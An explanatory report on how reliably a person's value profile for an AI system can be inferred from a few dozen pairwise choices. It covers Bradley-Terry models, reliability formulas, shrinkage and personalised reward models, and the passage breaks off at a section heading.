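# How reliable are individual value profiles inferred from a few dozen comparisons?

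## What a value profile is and what makes it reliable

A value profile is a set of numbers that describes how much one person cares about each of several things. In a profile meant for an AI system, these are usually features of the system's responses, such as directness, caution or brevity, and each feature's number is called its weight. Developers usually infer the weights from people's choices, because few people could state them directly. A program shows someone perhaps 5 to 60 pairs of options, records which option they pick from each pair, and calculates the weights that best explain the picks. Economists and psychologists used this method long before AI developers did, to study choices between gambles, travel routes and household appliances.

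A few dozen choices provide little data, and people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. A profile inferred from those choices may be a fair record of what someone cares about, or it may mostly reflect which pairs they happened to be shown. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a model of how people choose and a definition of reliability.

### From choices to weights

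Suppose the developer of an AI assistant wants to know how one user, Maya, likes it to answer. She sees 20 pairs of responses that differ only in that one is a step more direct, and she picks the more direct one 15 times. She then sees 20 pairs that differ only in caution, and picks the more cautious one 12 times. Her odds are 3 to 1 for directness and 1.5 to 1 for caution. The natural logarithms of those odds, 1.10 and 0.41, are the weights that make up her value profile.

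The profile can now predict a choice Maya has not yet made. If response A is one step more direct and response B is one step more cautious, subtracting her caution weight from her directness weight gives 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2. Maya should therefore pick A about twice as often as B, or 67 percent of the time.

This is the Bradley-Terry model at work. Each option has a score, and the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores. If the scores of A and B are a and b, then

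P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is the same as log [P / (1 − P)] = a − b

In a value profile, an option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the person's weight for it. Real pairs differ in several features at once, so the weights can't be found by counting choices. Instead, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure as adjusting the scores to maximize the average log-probability of the preferred responses. An ordinary reward model combines many people's choices into one set of scores, but Maya's profile has to rest largely on her own choices.

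That makes it fragile. Had she picked the more direct response 16 times instead of 15, her weight would be 1.39, and with 14 picks it would be 0.85. Had she picked it all 20 times, there would be no finite answer at all, since any weight, however large, could be larger still and fit better. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the general condition for finite scores: however one splits the options into two groups, some option in the second group must have beaten one in the first. With few choices per person the condition often fails, and the usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the population average. (How many comparisons the model needs is a calculation of its own.)

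The *Guide* also lists the formula's assumptions and notes that real preferences often violate them. Preferences must be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single score must determine every choice, only the difference in scores may matter, and choices must be independent of one another. The single score is restrictive because a profile adds up its several weights, so enough brevity can always make up for a little dishonesty. The model does not fit someone who would never accept that trade, however many choices they make.

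### Where the formula comes from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first described the model in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an assumption he called the choice axiom. As Hamilton and colleagues state it, the chance of picking an item from a small set equals its chance in a larger set, divided by the combined chances in the larger set of the items that remain. Suppose Maya chooses among three responses, picking A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. If C is removed, she should pick A two thirds of the time and B one third, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1. When choices obey this rule, each option can be given a positive number, and its chance of being picked is that number divided by the total for the set. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

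*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) illustrates a well-known weakness of the axiom with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. People who are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle will take the pony about half the time when offered all three, but Luce's model predicts one third. Pairwise comparisons avoid this case because they offer only two options, but the axiom still strictly requires odds to multiply. If Maya favours A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, she must favour A over C by 6 to 1. Experimenters have tested such conditions with repeated choices between gambles.

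Bradley-Terry scores depend only on how often each option won, which also limits how well they can reveal muddled preferences. If Maya picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, her fitted scores are the same as if she had made all three choices the other way, and the model treats the circle only as noise.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always judge the same one better. He concluded that the impression each sample makes varies around a typical value, and that the person reports whichever impression is higher at the moment. This is a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score, a random term is added to it, and the option with the higher total is chosen. Normally distributed random terms give Thurstone's model, and terms from the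 Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, give exactly the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually fit data very similarly, so the choice between them matters little.

Daniel McFadden made the idea a working tool of economics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. McFadden later credited the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak in Access Magazine. The 1976 survey notes that one person whose tastes fluctuate from choice to choice is mathematically equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed but different tastes, each of whom chooses once. Economists welcomed this equivalence because it let them keep the assumption that each consumer is consistent. But it also means that a model can fit a crowd's choices well without showing whether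 any one member would choose the same way tomorrow. Only repeated choices by the same person can show that.

### Strong preferences or steady choices

Maya's weight of 1.10 looks like a measure of how much she cares about directness. It is really a measure of how much she cares relative to how erratically she chooses. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show why in two lines. Write the score a person gives an option as

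U = α·x + ε/σ

where x stands for the option's features, α for how much the person cares about them, ε for a random term of standard size and σ for the person's steadiness, so that a larger σ means less noise. Scores have no natural unit, so multiplying everything by σ changes no choice:

U = (ασ)·x + ε

The choices depend only on the product ασ. Suppose another user, Tom, has weights of 2.20 and 0.81, twice Maya's. Tom may care twice as much about both features, or he may care exactly as much as she does and choose with half the noise. Asking more questions can't distinguish these cases, because even unlimited answers would reveal only the probability of each choice, and those probabilities are the same in both cases. The ratio of the weights doesn't depend on the noise, so we can still tell that both Tom and Maya value a step of directness about 2.7 times as much as a step of caution.

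Fiebig and colleagues (2010) tried to get round this in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. They took much of the difference between consumers to be a matter of scale, with all of a person's weights rising or falling together because some people choose more randomly. Hess and Train answer that weights can move together for other reasons. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing. A fitted correlation of 0.3 between those two weights would combine that tendency with differences in how randomly people choose and with anything that lowers the correlation. No analysis of the choices can separate these causes, and because the problem is algebraic, it is hard to see a way around it. If all of Maya's weights shrink between March and April, for example, she may just have been tired in April and chosen more randomly.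 The practical lesson is to compare ratios of weights, or to rescale every profile to the same total, before concluding that one person cares more about honesty than another.

The random term also covers more than indecision. Hess and Train define it by what the model leaves out, which includes firm tastes. If Maya loves jokes and her profile has no weight for humour, her choices will look erratic in the program's results even if she would repeat every one of them.

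### Reliability

Give many people the same kind of comparisons and their estimated weights will differ, partly because the people differ and partly because of error. Reliability is the first part as a share of the whole:

R = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between measured profiles are all error, to 1, where they are all real. If the distributions are normal and two people are picked at random, the one with the higher measured weight truly has the higher weight 75 percent of the time at a reliability of 0.5, 85 percent at 0.8, and 90 percent at 0.9. Reliability also determines how far to shrink a measured weight toward the average. At 0.5, the best guess for someone who measures one point above average is half a point above average.

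Nobody observes the true variance, so researchers estimate R from repeated measurement. They give each person two or more separate sets of comparisons, fit a profile to each set, and compute an intraclass correlation:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

Here k is the number of profiles per person, B is the mean square between people, and W is the mean square within people, both from a standard analysis of variance. If everyone's two profiles match perfectly, W is zero and the ICC is 1. If Maya's two profiles differ from each other as much as they differ from Tom's, the ICC is about 0.

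More comparisons reduce the error. With n times as many, the error variance falls to about one nth of its size while the true variance stays put, and a little rearranging gives the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

R(n) = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

If 20 comparisons give a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.67 for 40 comparisons, 0.8 for 80, and 0.9 for 180. Researchers also use the formula to estimate reliability from a single sitting. They split 40 choices into two halves, correlate the weights inferred from each half, and use that correlation to estimate the reliability of all 40. The formula holds only if the later comparisons are as good as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when someone has to judge 180 pairs of chatbot responses.

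R depends on the population as well as on the test. The same 40 comparisons yield a lower R among people who largely agree, because their true values vary less. Using raw weights can also inflate R. A careful chooser gets large weights on both occasions and a careless one gets small weights on both, so the two sets of profiles agree about who is careful even if they contain little information about who values what. A strong resemblance between Maya's first and second profiles also proves little on its own, because if nearly everyone puts accuracy first and jokes last, her first profile will resemble Tom's second as well. A better check is whether her first profile resembles her own second profile more than it resembles Tom's.

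A profile is reliable, in this sense, if a fresh sample of comparisons on the same day would reproduce it. People who build profiles usually also want them to last, and testing that requires two sets of comparisons collected weeks apart. They want profiles to measure values, which consistent answers don't prove. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a critique of the human ratings used in AI training, that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give very repeatable answers about something other than what the researcher meant. Finally, they want the profile to help the person, and testing that requires a trial in which people use a system with and without their profile. An accurate, lasting profile could still be useless if the person's tastes are so close to the average that an average profile would serve them just as well.

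### Why people change their answers

Maya might pick A on Monday and B when she sees the same pair again. At least four things could explain the change, and they call for different remedies.

Her changed answer may be noise of Thurstone's kind, meaning that she leans towards A as much as before but the random term went the other way this time. Asking more questions averages this noise out. The change may instead be drift, meaning that her weights have moved and the profile is out of date, which more questions on Monday would not have prevented. The interval between the answers helps to separate the two, because drift produces more changed answers as time passes, while noise produces as many after an hour as after a month, provided people have forgotten what they said.

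The third possibility is that she had no settled preference to report and put one together when asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the evidence for this, including an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between a safe bet (11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, otherwise a loss of 24) and a long shot (2 chances in 12 of winning 79, otherwise a loss of 5). They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two about equally often, yet 87 percent of those who had chosen the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot. Across all players the figure was 88 percent, so a player's choice barely predicted which bet they would price higher. Noise does not produce that pattern. Players focused more on the odds when choosing and more on the money when setting prices.

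Slovic's review also describes a result more relevant to value profiles. When respondents chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 percent took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4 percent of their answers implied the same preference. People choosing directly seem to favour whichever consideration is most prominent and easiest to defend. Since pairwise comparisons are direct choices, a profile built from them may overstate such considerations. It would do so every time, so a retest in the same format would not reveal the error. Slovic does report that preference reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but people comparing chatbot responses get none of these.

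The last possibility is that Maya has no view on the question and answers only because somebody asked. The political scientist Philip Converse made the case for such non-attitudes in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from random answers. The changes didn't look like gradual shifts in opinion, because answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. Ghafouri and colleagues find similar behaviour in ratings of AI responses. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

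A Bradley-Terry fit does not distinguish someone with no opinion from someone finely torn, because both choose each option half the time and get a weight of zero. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that models with extra parameters for each annotator could solve this problem. They reply that an answer with no information needs different handling from one that holds only for a particular wording. For predicting Maya's next pick, a weight of zero is right in both cases. But the difference matters a lot for a claim about what she values or a decision made on her behalf, and detecting it takes reworded questions or a "no opinion" option.

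### What repeated answers can show

Many of the studies on this subject report how often people gave the same answer twice, and that figure is easy to misread. Suppose Maya picks A with probability p each time a certain question comes up, and her answers are independent. Two answers match if both are A or both are B:

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Response stability is how often a person gives their more frequent answer when the same comparison is repeated. If they choose one of the two options with probability p, stability is the larger of p and 1 − p. At 85 percent stability, two independent answers to the same comparison match with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 percent.

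| Response stability | Retest agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 85% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

To go the other way, with r for retest agreement, stability is (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

Stability also limits how well a profile can predict. Even a perfect profile of Maya's leanings would predict her single answers to this question only 85 percent of the time, because the other 15 percent are chance. A model that scores 80 percent here is close to that limit. The limit is higher than the 75 percent agreement between her own two answers, because her earlier answer is also partly chance. That agreement will overstate her stability if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, and will understate how stable she was on either day if her weights drift between the two occasions.

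Applying the formula to average retest agreement sets the ceiling on a profile's accuracy too high, unless every question is equally stable. Suppose Maya answers ten questions the same way every time and ten others by tossing a coin. Her retest agreement is 75 percent, which the formula would turn into a stability of 85 percent. Her true average stability is 75 percent, and no profile could predict her answers more accurately than that on average.

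The same thing happens across people. Converse's 13 in 20 could come from a public in which everyone gives their usual answer 77 percent of the time, or equally from one in which 30 percent of people never waver and 70 percent answer at random. The second is closer to what Converse believed. Everyone in the first public has a leaning worth measuring, while most people in the second have none. We can't tell the two publics apart by asking each person two or three times. A fourth answer separates them only slightly, since 36 percent of the first public would give the same answer all four times, compared with 39 percent of the second.

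## How many comparisons the choice model itself requires

Value profiles are less reliable when people get tired, change their minds or answer questions they have no view on, but they can be unreliable even without these problems. Suppose Maya's weights never change and she follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Her answers are still partly random, so a few dozen of them determine her weights only roughly. Standard statistical theory gives the size of this error, and hence the smallest number of comparisons that could work for an ideal respondent. Real people can be expected to need more. The figures for value profiles below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

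### The information in one choice

Maya's directness weight of 1.10 came from 15 picks in 20. If her true probability is 75 percent, chance alone moves the count by about two picks either way, which corresponds to weights from 0.62 to 1.73.

Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals about a weight with a quantity called Fisher information. It equals the square of the rate at which the answer's probability changes with the weight, divided by the answer's variance. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability p of picking an option changes at the rate p(1 − p)x, where x is the difference between the two options on the feature. A single answer has variance p(1 − p). So

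information = [p(1 − p)x]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)x²

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the odds are even, where it equals 1/4. Now measure each feature on a scale where x has variance 1 across the pairs, and let the features vary independently of one another. An average comparison then carries at most 1/4 unit of information about each weight, and N comparisons carry at most N/4. In large samples the standard error of an estimate is one over the square root of the information, so

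standard error ≥ 2/√N

For Maya, the information formula gives weights of 1.10 ± 0.52 for directness and 0.41 ± 0.46 for caution. Her caution weight is within one standard error of zero, so those 20 pairs are only weak evidence that she likes caution.

Her 40 questions were also wasteful, because each pair differed in only one feature. If all 40 had differed in both features, every answer would have counted towards both weights, and the smallest possible standard error would have been 0.32 instead of 0.45. This is why the number of features does not appear in the formula. (It does matter once the features become numerous.)

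### From standard error to reliability

Whether an error of 0.3 is large depends on how much people differ. Suppose a weight varies between people with standard deviation τ. The true variance is then τ², the error variance is at least 4/N, and the definition of reliability gives

R ≤ τ² / (τ² + 4/N), or equivalently N ≥ 4R / (τ²(1 − R))

*How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) proves that three common definitions of reliability give different values for most tests but the same value when a test is equally informative about everyone. That value is Iτ²/(Iτ² + 1), where I is the information. The formula above is the special case I = N/4.

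If τ = 0.5, for example, someone whose weight is one standard deviation above zero picks the option with one more unit of the feature 62 percent of the time, when nothing else differs. At two standard deviations, it is 73 percent. With these moderate differences in taste, the reliability is at most N/(N + 16).

| Comparisons | Smallest standard error | Highest reliability | Two profiles of one person agree | Profile agrees with true weights |
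|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 63% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 69% | 77% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 73% | 80% |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 79% | 85% |
| 144 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 86% | 90% |

The fourth column answers a practical question. If a developer builds two profiles of Maya from separate sets of comparisons and asks each which of two new responses she would prefer, how often do they name the same one? When weights are normally distributed around zero, and so are the errors, the score differences that the two profiles predict have correlation R. Two such quantities have the same sign with probability

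1 − arccos(R)/π

Two 30-comparison profiles of the same unchanging person agree 73 percent of the time, about halfway between the 50 percent expected of unrelated profiles and perfect agreement. The last column replaces R with √R, the correlation between an estimated weight and the true one. This column shows how often a profile favours the same response as the person's true weights, not how often it predicts a single answer.

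Lee notes that the psychometrician Jum Nunnally recommended a reliability of 0.70 for early-stage research and 0.90 for applied decisions. With τ = 0.5, reaching these levels takes at least 38 and 144 comparisons, respectively. A few dozen choices might therefore be enough to study how values differ across a population, but they fall well short of the usual standard for decisions about one person.

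The number of comparisons needed is very sensitive to τ. Halving τ to 0.25 raises the number needed for a reliability of 0.90 from 144 to 576, while doubling it to 1 lowers the number to 36. This helps explain why rules from other fields can mislead. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets in which judges compared things such as exam scripts, and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. But the fitted scores in such studies typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5. With ten comparisons, the formula allows a reliability of 0.85 at τ = 1.5 but only 0.38 at τ = 0.5. Those studies also combine many judges' answers to score an item, whereas a value profile uses one judge's answers to describe that judge.

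### What raises the number further

The bound assumes that every choice is close to 50–50. If Maya picks one option 75 percent of the time, each answer provides three quarters of the maximum information. At 90 percent, it provides 36 percent, so she would need 2.8 times as many comparisons. Studying only people with moderate tastes doesn't avoid this problem, because moderate weights on many features add up to strong preferences between particular responses. With ten independent features and τ = 0.5, the log-odds of a typical person's choices have a variance of 2.5 across pairs. The average of p(1 − p) then falls from 0.25 to 0.17, which raises the required number of comparisons from 144 to about 210.

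Correlated features cause a separate problem. More cautious responses are often longer, so someone who keeps picking them may like caution or length. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) shows that the standard error of a weight is inversely proportional to how much its feature still varies when the other features are held fixed. For two features with correlation ρ, this multiplies the number of comparisons required by 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 raises 144 comparisons to 192, and a correlation of 0.9 raises them to 758. A developer who writes the pairs can vary caution and length separately, but one who uses a chatbot's ordinary responses may not be able to.

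### Why shared values raise agreement

The agreement figures in the table apply to a population in which the average person is indifferent to every feature. The figures are considerably higher when nearly everyone shares some preferences.

Suppose the average weight on each of many features is 1 or −1, and individuals still vary around that average with τ = 0.5. With the error at its minimum, two 30-comparison profiles of Maya agree on about 86 percent of random comparisons. Without shared preferences they would agree on 73 percent, and reaching 86 would take about 144 comparisons per profile. But Maya's profile also agrees with Tom's on about 76 percent, because both of them like what most people like, so only ten of the 86 points are specific to her. The reliability of the differences between people is still at most 0.65, since adding the same number to everybody's weight on a feature changes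 neither the true variance nor the error variance. It would be somewhat lower, because shared preferences make choices lopsided and each answer less informative.

### Too many weights for the data

The usual fitting method fails outright when the model has more weights than the comparisons can support. Maya's hypothetical 20 picks out of 20, which left her without a finite weight, was the simplest case. The same failure occurs whenever some combination of weights predicts every recorded choice correctly. With many features, such a combination can exist even when no single feature explains her choices, because there are so many ways to combine them.

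Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when finite estimates exist for normally distributed features. In very large datasets, these estimates almost always exist below a certain ratio of weights to comparisons and almost never above it. For someone who answers by tossing a coin, that boundary is half a weight per comparison, a result Candès and Sur credit to Thomas Cover. Genuine preferences lower the boundary because consistent answers are easier to predict perfectly, so as the ratio rises, users with the firmest values lose finite estimates first. A habit of clicking on one side also lowers it, to about a quarter of a weight per comparison for someone who picks the left-hand option 90 percent of the time regardless of content.

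For choices without a side bias, their formula for the boundary is

boundary = minimum over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²]

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and the subscript means negative values count as zero. V measures how strongly a pair's features favour one option, and is positive if the person picked that option and negative otherwise. With ten features and τ = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.38 weights per comparison, so a ten-weight profile needs at least 26 comparisons to exist.

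The boundary is blurred at a few dozen comparisons, though *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) describes it as sharp even for finite datasets. Candès and Sur prove that the transition band narrows only with the square root of the number of comparisons. For someone who answers by coin toss, in a model with ten weights, the exact chance that no finite solution exists is 50 percent after 20 comparisons and 3 percent after 30. Among people with real preferences, only some 30-comparison profiles would have a finite solution.

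Even when estimates exist, they can be poor. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, examined the rule of thumb that five or ten observations per weight are enough. They set the variance of the log-odds at 5, as twenty independent features with τ = 0.5 would produce. With five observations per weight, the fitted weights were about 1.5 times their true size, and the standard error was 4.75/√N, compared with 2.66/√N in the textbook theory and 2/√N in the best case. With ten observations per weight, the weights were 17 percent too large and the standard error was 3.35/√N.

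With 20 weights and 100 comparisons, reliability should be at most 0.86 according to the simple bound, but Sur and Candès's figures imply about 0.71. With 200 comparisons, the two values are 0.93 and 0.86. Their simulations used thousands of observations, so their theory is only a rough guide at 100, though there is little reason to expect reliability in small samples to be higher than it predicts.

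The inflation multiplies all the weights by about the same factor, so it matters less than the extra noise if only the ratios between weights are needed. But it has a large effect on predictions. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 raises a predicted probability of 70 percent to 78 percent, and pushes higher probabilities closer to certainty. A system that asks for confirmation only when it is unsure of Maya's wishes would therefore ask too rarely.

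### What shrinkage gains and hides

Shrinkage prevents both the infinite weights and the worst overconfidence. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simple form of it to personalise chatbot responses. Their method describes each user by a short list of weights on shared scoring functions and subtracts from the fit a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For very large weights, the penalty exceeds any improvement in fit, so a finite solution always exists. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, used a fuller version for households choosing an electricity supplier. They first estimated how tastes vary across all customers, then combined that distribution with each customer's own choices.

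If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate for one person is

R × (own estimate) + (1 − R) × (population average)

Shrinkage helps most when data are scarce. With τ = 0.5 and ten comparisons, the typical error of an unshrunken weight is at least 0.63. Giving Maya the population average would produce a typical error of 0.5, so her unshrunken individual profile is less accurate than one that ignores her answers. The break-even point is 4/τ² comparisons, or 16 here. Shrinkage reduces the error at ten comparisons to 0.39, which is lower than either.

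But shrinkage adds no information about who differs from whom. If every profile rests on equally informative comparisons, shrinkage multiplies every deviation from the average by the same factor, so the correlation between first and second profiles doesn't change. The profiles only look steadier, because two weights for the same person, each estimated from ten comparisons, typically differ by 0.89 before shrinkage and 0.34 after. Giving everyone the average profile without collecting any comparisons would produce perfect retest agreement.

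Pulling estimates toward the average makes them less accurate for unusual people. Someone whose true weight is 1.5, three standard deviations from the average, would receive an estimate of 0.58 on average after ten comparisons and 0.98 after thirty. This is a good tradeoff for a developer who wants the lowest average error, but a worse one for a user who wanted a personal profile because the default did not suit them.

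Shrinkage can also change a reported reliability, because comparisons are not equally informative about everyone. People with strong preferences make lopsided choices, so their scores have larger errors. A strict definition of reliability averages the errors of unshrunken scores, and these people can dominate that average. A lenient definition uses the uncertainty left after shrinkage. Lee computed both for 889 datasets from psychological tests and surveys. Reliability was below 0.80 in 30 percent of the datasets under the lenient definition and in 52 percent under the strict one. A reliability figure for a value profile is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which definition it uses.

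### Choosing the next question

Since close calls carry the most information, a program can ask fewer questions by asking only about close calls. But it can't know in advance which pairs are close, because that depends on the weights it is estimating. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) treats this as a general feature of the model, in which the best set of comparisons changes with the unknown scores. Adaptive questioning addresses this by estimating the weights after each answer and using the estimate to pick the next pair.

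*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing pairs that the person seems equally likely to decide either way and that test the most uncertain combination of feature weights. If Maya's directness weight is fairly clear but her caution weight isn't, the next pair might combine a large difference in caution with just enough difference in directness to balance it.

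They also prove a limit that applies to any method of choosing questions, in a related model where each user is a point in a space of d dimensions and prefers nearby items. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. After i answers, the mean squared error is therefore at least

d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

Halving the typical error in a profile with d dimensions takes at least d answers, so a profile with ten dimensions needs at least ten. Noisy answers raise that number, because each one provides less information. If a person gives their usual answer only 85 percent of the time, each answer provides at most 0.39 bits. When the differences between options have a fixed size, the error cannot fall faster than 2/√N, where N is the number of answers, because that bound already assumes the best case, in which the person is equally likely to choose either option on every question.

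Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, compared random questions with adaptive ones, which are those whose answers the program can predict with the least certainty. Under idealised conditions, one adaptive question replaces between 1/(4e) and 1/(2e) random ones, where e is the share of answers that even the best weights would predict wrongly. That is 5 to 10 random questions when e is 5 percent, and 1 to 2 when it is 25 percent. In their simulations, random selection needed up to five times as many questions as adaptive selection when the two kinds of answer were easy to tell apart, and less than 1.1 times as many when they were not.

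Individual preferences tend to be relatively noisy. In the example with ten features and τ = 0.5, Maya's true weights would mispredict about a quarter of her answers. Choosing each comparison perfectly based on her earlier answers would reduce the number needed from 210 to 144, a factor of about 1.45. This would only recover the information lost to lopsided choices.

A program could use fewer comparisons if the options in each pair differed more. Information grows with the square of the difference between options, so doubling the differences while keeping the odds even would cut 144 comparisons to 36. Shenfeld and colleagues generate pairs of responses that differ as much as possible in the direction where their model's estimate is most uncertain, and they report that 10 to 20 questions are then enough to set a user's weights. Whether large contrasts work this well depends on how people respond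 to them. Canal and colleagues consider three possibilities. In the first, a wider gap between options keeps making the answer more informative. In the second, the width makes no difference, and in the third, people choose almost at random when the options are very far apart.

Adaptive questions also make reliability harder to judge. The usual statistic for comparison data takes the variance of the fitted scores, subtracts their average squared standard error, and divides the result by that same variance. Kinnear and colleagues cite evidence that adaptive pairing inflates this statistic. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* adds that it may be too high when the true variance is below one, and with τ = 0.5 that variance is 0.25. A developer who builds profiles adaptively would do better to check them against a separate set of questions.

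### A theorem about repeated comparisons

A recent theorem seems to give a much smaller number. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each person must compare the same two AI models on the same task before a researcher can rank the models by their average value to the whole population. They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but they let tastes differ between people in any way.

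One comparison per person isn't enough to show which model users prefer on average, however many people take part. Suppose three quarters of users mildly prefer model A, with log-odds of 0.8, and one quarter strongly prefer model B, with log-odds of 3. Model A wins 53 percent of single comparisons, and collecting more of them would only estimate that figure more precisely. Yet the average log-odds favour B by 0.15. The two measures disagree because B's supporters have nearly four times the log-odds of A's supporters, but choose their preferred model only 95 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent.

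Repeated comparisons reveal how strong each preference is. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average value between any two models. Aiyer and Shao show that the number of repeats needed grows as 1/Δ² for a simple method that estimates each person's preference within a fixed range and averages the results. Cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them, and averaging over more people does not remove the bias. For three better methods, the number of repeats needed grows only as log(1/Δ).

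They also prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. With d repeats per person, the data determine only the first d moments of the distribution of choice probabilities (its mean, the mean of its squares, and so on). Two populations can match on all of these moments and still rank the models in opposite orders. The same limit explains why two or three interviews could not distinguish between Converse's two possible publics.

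One of the three methods stops after a random number of comparisons and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. It has the same maximum, but its average number of comparisons stays constant however small Δ becomes. In simulations, that average was between 1 and 2.24 per person and task.

Two comparisons are still too few to describe Maya. The method's estimates are wildly wrong for most individuals, but they are nearly right on average because errors in opposite directions cancel across many people. The number of people and tasks it needs grows roughly as 1/Δ². Averaging across people doesn't reduce the error in an individual profile, so the 2/√N limit applies in full to Maya's own answers.

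Aiyer and Shao treat every task separately, so Maya's preference on a coding question gives no information about her preference on a medical one. A value profile instead assumes that the same weights apply to both, which allows 60 different comparisons to count towards a single weight. If that assumption is false, the table's figures for 60 comparisons are too optimistic.

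## Personalised reward models tested on simulated users

If tastes differ moderately, 30 comparisons give a value profile a reliability of at most 0.65. Yet developers of personalised reward models, which predict the responses a particular person will prefer, often report success with 30 or fewer. Choi, Cho and colleagues describe eight answers from a new user as sufficient (*CoPL*, 2025), Shenfeld and colleagues ask for 10 to 20, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues ask for 30 (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, 2025). Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, so how far it applies to Maya depends on how those users choose.

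### Learning the features once

These methods need few comparisons from each new person because they learn most of the model from other people. Judging how cautious or direct a response is takes a large model and many examples, but the judgement can be the same for everyone. Maya and Tom differ only in how much weight they give to caution and directness. A developer starts with comparisons from many people, each labelled with an anonymous rater number. A program uses these to learn a set of scoring functions, known as reward features, and a set of weights for each rater. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

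The result is a value profile like Maya's, except that nobody has to choose the features in advance. Fitting the weights is a logistic regression, which a computer can solve reliably. This method needs far fewer answers from each user than training a separate model on that user's answers alone. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such a model needed more than 500 answers from one simulated user to reach its full performance.

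The drawback is that a profile can contain only what the frozen features measure. If the original raters never disagreed about jokes, the program is unlikely to learn a feature for humour, and no number of answers from Maya will add one.

### Many raters or many answers

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how misleading the training data can be. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs, and each of the model's predictions incurs a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in the data differs from the average loss across the whole population by at most

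(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (within/n + between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here "within" is the variance of the loss from pair to pair for the same rater, and "between" is the variance of the raters' average losses. Extra answers from the same raters reduce only the within-rater term. Suppose the two variances are 0.05 and 0.01, and δ is 5 percent. With 60 raters judging ten pairs each, the bound is 0.068, and more pairs from the same raters can't bring it below 0.061. With 600 raters judging one pair each, the total number of comparisons is the same but the bound is 0.029. Barreto and colleagues conclude that, in theory, the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one comparison from each of as many raters as possible.

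That plan would be useless for profiling anyone. It would also make the shared features hard to learn, because one choice per rater isn't enough to distinguish a crowd with different tastes from one erratic person. For a single new user, the "between" term disappears, and both the bound and the standard error of a weight fall roughly as one over the square root of that user's number of comparisons. So the theory gives no reason to expect that a few comparisons are enough to profile an individual, and the case for using 10 or 30 rests on experiments.

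### Users who like or dislike 13 things

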